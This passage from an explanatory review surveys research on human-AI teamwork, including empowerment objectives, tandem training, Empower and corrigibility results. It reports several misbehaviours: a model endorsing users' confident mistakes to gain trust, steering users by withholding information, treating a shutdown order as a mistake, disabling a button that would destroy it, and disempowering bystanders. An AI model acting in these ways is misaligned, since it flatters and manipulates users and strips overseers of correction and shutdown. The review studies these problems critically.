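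Amin and colleagues call this a tradeoff between *complementarity*, or being right where people are weak, and *alignment*, which here means agreeing with people. They prove that when the two aims conflict, each further gain in agreement reduces complementarity by a larger amount as the model approaches the greatest agreement it can achieve. They therefore train one model for each aim and show the person the advice of whichever model is more confident.

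The researchers tested the idea on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognize, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. A simulated person, based on real people's answers, made the human decisions and was right 65.1% of the time when working alone.

| AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
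| Two models, one for each aim | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The pair of models produced the best team. But the same pair would have been right 82.6% of the time without the person, so her involvement lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. This happened even though the researchers had stopped training each model at about human accuracy to leave room for her to contribute. The team therefore did better than the person alone but didn't achieve human-AI synergy.

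The method is also questionable as a way to support human judgment. This model of behavior assumes that the person ignores the AI whenever she feels sure, so the AI's agreement in those cases can't improve her decisions and only makes her more willing to follow it in others. The agreeing model learns from people's answers, including their mistakes. A user could reasonably object if she found out that her assistant endorsed her confident mistakes to gain her trust.

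### Training on whole workflows

Trust also changes over weeks of work. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a developer who at first accepts a coding assistant's suggestions quickly, starts checking them after some turn out wrong, and relaxes again when the assistant proves reliable. They propose to train AI on the whole sequence:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,].$$

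The reward $r_t$ at each step $t$ depends on the situation, what the person and the AI do, and their whole interaction so far. Training can change only $\pi$, the AI's way of acting. CollabLLM's objective covers the next few turns of one conversation, while this one could cover a project lasting months. It could penalize a suggestion that the developer likes today if that suggestion leads her to stop checking the code.

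The paper is a research agenda that grew out of a workshop with 70 participants, and it doesn't train a model. Reinforcement learning usually needs a lot of data, and months of real teamwork are expensive to record. Someone would also have to define the reward, for example by deciding how much a developer's ability to review code is worth compared with finishing sooner.

Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that good teamwork depends mostly on workflow design, not training. The large differences between scaffolds in *AM-Bench* give that objection some support. They answer that a model's behavior changes what people check and delegate, so a company can't settle everything through workflow design. They also acknowledge that an AI rewarded for long-term results might steer its users, for example by withholding information or making them too skeptical, because this improves the outcome.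 They consider this a reason to study such training carefully.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the leading developers already train on whole conversations or workflows. Chen and colleagues note that real deployments are often in private companies, which don't publish their interaction data. Anthropic has said it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but it could do that with or without rewards that account for later turns. The experiments with CollabLLM and with different simulators used models of 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. A frontier model might gain less from the same training, since models like GPT-5 already ask for missing information fairly well, or it might gain more because it can use the answers better.

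### When the person adds nothing

An AI rewarded for the joint result has a reason to involve people only as long as their involvement improves that result. In the job advertisement example, the manager never made a mistake. If she sometimes does, an agent that is 80% sure the advertisement is good should still ask her, provided she makes the right call more than two-thirds of the time. An agent that is 99% sure should ask only if she is right more than 98% of the time. As the agent gets better at predicting what she wants, the same objective will lead it to stop asking her.

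Sometimes an AI is plainly right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves more generally that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. If the person isn't, some disobedience gets them better results.

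The argument depends on the agent having a good model of what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in this model can remove the agent's reason to obey a shutdown instruction. Suppose the hiring agent's designers assumed that a manager wants either to finish the delayed product or to sell more of the old one. If a manager who instead wants to shrink the company tells the agent to stop hiring, neither goal it considers possible explains the order, and it may treat the order as a mistake. Carey prefers systems that follow shutdown commands even when most of their design is wrong, for instance because one small part has been checked thoroughly.

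Even an agent that predicts her perfectly can take a decision away from her. If it correctly infers from her old messages that she would put the delayed product first, a plan based on that inference earns the full team reward. Letting her make the choice herself would not raise the reward, and the time she spent on it would lower it. She would probably be glad to have the agent settle salaries and start dates this way. But if she wants to set the company's priorities herself, the objective needs a separate term for leaving that choice to her. Methods such as Empower try to supply that term.

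## Training models to leave decisions to the person

Researchers have also tried rewards meant to preserve a person's control or understanding of the work. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. *Tandem training* rewards a model for work that a weaker partner can continue.

### Influence instead of goals

If the manager picks a product and the agent follows her choice, her action determines the outcome, so her empowerment is high. If the agent finishes the delayed product whatever she says, her empowerment is zero, even if she wanted that product.

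The usual measure of this influence is the *mutual information* between the person's action $A$ and a later state of the world $S$:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

$H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows her action. If she is equally likely to pick either product and the agent always obeys, her influence is 1 bit. If the agent obeys 90% of the time and does the opposite the other 10%, her influence is 0.53 bits.

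The original 2005 definition of empowerment takes the highest value over all the ways a person could act. Later work often uses *effective empowerment*, which is based on how the person actually acts. If the manager picks the delayed product 90% of the time, her effective empowerment is only 0.47 bits, even with a perfectly obedient agent, because her choice is usually predictable.

An assistance game requires the machine to work out the person's goal, but an empowerment objective doesn't. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that controls four doors and a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses her goal may guess wrong and open only B, while one that maximizes her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two wouldn't increase her empowerment, because one is too small for her and the other leads to the same place as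 C.

They tested this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a person. An assistant that had to infer the goal from two candidates always succeeded if the true goal was one of them. If it wasn't, the assistant succeeded only 55% of the time and sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when goal inference worked well, so inferring the goal is better if an assistant can reliably identify what someone wants.

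Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with an AI copilot that could override their controls. Adding a rough measure of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. Players rated their control higher, but that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Hovering keeps many landing sites within reach, but the player eventually has to land.

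Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a way to estimate effective empowerment in more complex settings. They tested their assistant in three kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked, with a model that imitated people as the player. The assistant scored higher in all three than one that inferred the player's reward. In the most cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 39 for the reward-inferring assistant and 69 for one that acted at random.

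They also prove that increasing a person's effective empowerment over a long enough horizon raises a lower bound on how well that person does, averaged over possible goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over every state of the world. The manager's goals don't fit this assumption, because she is less likely to aim for bankruptcy than for other possible states of her company.

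### Stopping at an uncertain choice

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to a coding assistant that suggests text while a programmer types. Such assistants often suggest a large block of code based on one wrong assumption, and the programmer then has to repair the code. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part of the code and then stop.

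To make a training example, Empower cuts an existing program at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of each token that follows, and Empower keeps the longest continuation that is still likely enough as a whole:

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{program so far}) < \eta \,\}.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the model's estimated probability, and the number $\eta$ sets the threshold. The probability of the whole continuation must stay above $2^{-\eta}$.

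Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Their running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5 (an $\eta$ of 1), the example ends after the third token, so the assistant learns to leave the fourth to the programmer.

A token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than there was uncertainty about the token itself, so writing a predictable token gives the programmer little influence, as measured by empowerment. An unpredictable token may also give her little influence, because a variable's name, for example, can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

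Ellis and colleagues would rather have the assistant stop than ask clarifying questions, which can interrupt the user's work. A similar assistant for the hiring plan might fill in the headings and current salaries, then stop after "Our first priority is". The manager would choose the priority herself, but without the options and likely consequences that a good question could have included.

### Empower in simulation and with programmers

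The main simulated test used 554 competitive programming problems, with the model Gemma 3 27B acting as the programmer. The model could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a little code. The test compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write suggestions of a fixed length.

| Assistant | Problems solved with Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
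| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

Empower's lead for Qwen3 8B shrank to two percentage points when a different model played the programmer. The simulation also favored caution because the programmer couldn't change earlier code, so any mistake it accepted was permanent. Gemma had also written the programs used for training, so the assistants had practiced predicting the same simulated programmer they later helped. Because the test never had Gemma work alone, some of Empower's advantage may come from interfering less.

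Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's. But Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, so people accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21.

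People deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.9 with the other assistant. But Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so people may have deleted a larger share of its text. It's also unclear from the study how much of the preference for Empower came from its stopping at the right places and how much from people seeing less text. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved more of the problem with Empower.

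The threshold was also much looser in the user study than in the simulation. In the simulation, $\eta$ was 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.80. In the user study it was 4, or about 0.06. In the four-token example, the strict setting would stop after the second token, while the loose one would continue past the uncertain fourth. The user study used the looser setting because people in a pilot tended to prefer it.

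Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments used competitive programming problems and that real code may need a better estimate of what is predictable. Longer work is also a problem, because the running product falls with every token. Even if each token were 99% predictable, a threshold of 0.5 would end the text after 68 tokens. An agent that writes thousands of lines would need a rule that applies to whole decisions.

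### Work that a partner can continue

Tandem training aims to keep a model's work understandable enough for someone else to take over. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a strong model and a weaker one write each solution together. A coin flip decides which model writes each word. The weaker model never changes, and the strong one learns from solutions that reach the right answer.

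In a hypothetical example, a clever shortcut gives the strong model the right answer 90% of the time when it works alone, but only 40% of the time when the weaker model writes half the words. A plainer method succeeds 85% of the time alone and 75% with the weaker model. Ordinary outcome training favors the shortcut, while tandem training favors the plainer method.

The researchers tested this on school mathematics with two versions of Llama 2 7B. The stronger version had learned a special arithmetic notation that the weaker one didn't use. The notation appeared in 99% of the stronger model's answers before tandem training and in none after 20 updates. Training the stronger model alone with the same algorithm left the notation at 99%, so the change came from training it with the weaker model. The stronger model's accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still above the weaker model's 24%, and drifted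 lower with more training. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to their simple learning algorithm, and a modified version of the algorithm reduced the decline.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a newer model, Qwen3 4B, and competition mathematics. The weaker partner was a frozen copy of the model from before training. In the test, the two models took turns writing one reasoning step each. The scores measure how often at least one of four attempts was right.

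| Training | Model alone | With the weaker partner | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome training | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Outcome training with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

Tandem training made the model a better partner and barely lowered its solo score. The benefit was small, about two points, because ordinary outcome training hadn't made the model a very bad partner.

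Jiao and colleagues switch writers between words because they expect a model to exploit longer turns. If control could change only at the end of a sentence, the strong model could keep control by never ending its sentences. An agent that had to consult a person at fixed points might similarly learn to avoid reaching those points.

Both studies used only models. Jiao and colleagues would like to train with partners that match particular levels of human skill, but say that good enough imitations of people don't yet exist. They also caution that a successful handoff doesn't prove understanding, since the partner may have corrected an error or solved part of the problem on its own. A person is also more likely to take over after half an hour than partway through a sentence.

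Handoffs remain difficult for much stronger models. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), all six models tested did worse when a chain of agents passed on notes than when one agent kept its memory. In later attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal 57% of the time as a chain and 74% of the time as a single agent with memory. The notes were inadequate largely because the agents writing them hadn't yet worked out the rules of the task.

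Tandem training could help the manager take over a half-written hiring plan, but it wouldn't stop the model from choosing her priorities on the first page, because the coin flips in training don't depend on which decisions are important.

### Where influence is the wrong measure

Predictable choices can matter a great deal. If an assistant knew only that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, it would value each approval at 0.19 bits, whether the command lists the files in a folder or deletes them. Unlike the earlier calculation of when to ask the manager a question, Empower's threshold leaves out the harm from a wrong guess, so a variable name and a payment are handled the same way if they are equally predictable.

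Having more options isn't always better, either. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticize standard empowerment for ignoring human error. They propose a measure of power based on how reliably a person could achieve each of many possible goals. In the simplest version, with $C_g$ as the person's chance of achieving goal $g$, it is

$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^2.$$

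Suppose every option on a menu serves a different goal, and a person picks the one she wants 88% of the time from two options, 60% from six and 28% from twenty. Her power by this measure is about 0.6 bits with two options, 1.1 with six and 0.6 with twenty. An assistant that maximized standard empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while one that maximized this measure would offer about six.

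The new measure also gives an assistant a reason to ask for confirmation, which standard empowerment doesn't. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the best assistant asks her to confirm once before acting. Worryingly, an assistant with the same objective would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. These results are theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

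Some goals require giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation. An assistant that maximized the family's options might discourage them from having the child. Similarly, an assistant that maximized the manager's options might steer her away from committing to one product, even though committing may be her best choice.

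Giving one person more influence can leave someone else with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in hundreds of small simulated grids and counted how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
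|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Rewarding the assistant for the user's empowerment did less harm than goal inference, and the difference was clear for the two more capable assistants. But it still harmed the bystander in at least a quarter of the grids. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment greatly reduced the harm, but the user also reached their goals less often. A similar conflict could arise in an office if a manager's assistant repeatedly reserved the only meeting room to keep her schedule flexible.

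People also don't want to make every decision. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill, and 59% do so when the task is faster or easier to do themselves. These are reasons to keep particular tasks, and an assistant can't identify those tasks just from how predictable the next step is. The manager's choice of font may be hard to predict, but the manager may still be glad to have someone else choose it.

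### A test on long tasks

None of these experiments compares an agent trained for empowerment with a standard coding agent on work that takes hours or days. A fair test would train two copies of the same base model, one on task success alone and the other on task success plus a reward for leaving choices to the user. Programmers would use both copies with the same tools, on projects where some important choices depend on their preferences.

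A third group should use the standard agent with a scaffold designed to bring decisions to the user's attention. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scaffold, Aporia, which asks the programmer yes-or-no design questions, keeps the answers in an editable list, and writes tests for each answer. In one example, a programmer is building a system for reviewing conference papers. Aporia asks whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, which reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers. An ordinary agent might have made that choice for him in the middle of a long plan.

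In a study with 14 programmers, participants' understanding of their programs matched the actual code more closely with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent. Aporia shows five questions at a time because people in earlier pilots felt overwhelmed when there were too many and had to wait when there were too few.

The test would need to measure several things besides whether the final code works:

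- **Who made the important choices.** Before the project starts, programmers and independent experts could list the choices they consider important. Researchers would then check who made each one, including those the agent never mentioned.
- **How much effort it took.** This includes time spent reading, answering and waiting. Ellis and colleagues used a simple version in their simulation, where a correct program scored less the more text the programmer had to read and write.
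- **Whether the person could take over.** Researchers could stop the agent at random points and ask the programmer to explain the code and continue. They should score partial progress, because completion alone can miss losses at a handoff when few people finish.
- **Whether people wanted the choices they got.** Researchers should ask once at the end and again some weeks later, when programmers have had to live with the code.
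- **What happened to colleagues.** An agent might give its user more freedom by changing code that other teams depend on.

If the standard agent with Aporia did as well on these measures as the specially trained one, a company could leave more decisions to its programmers without retraining the model.
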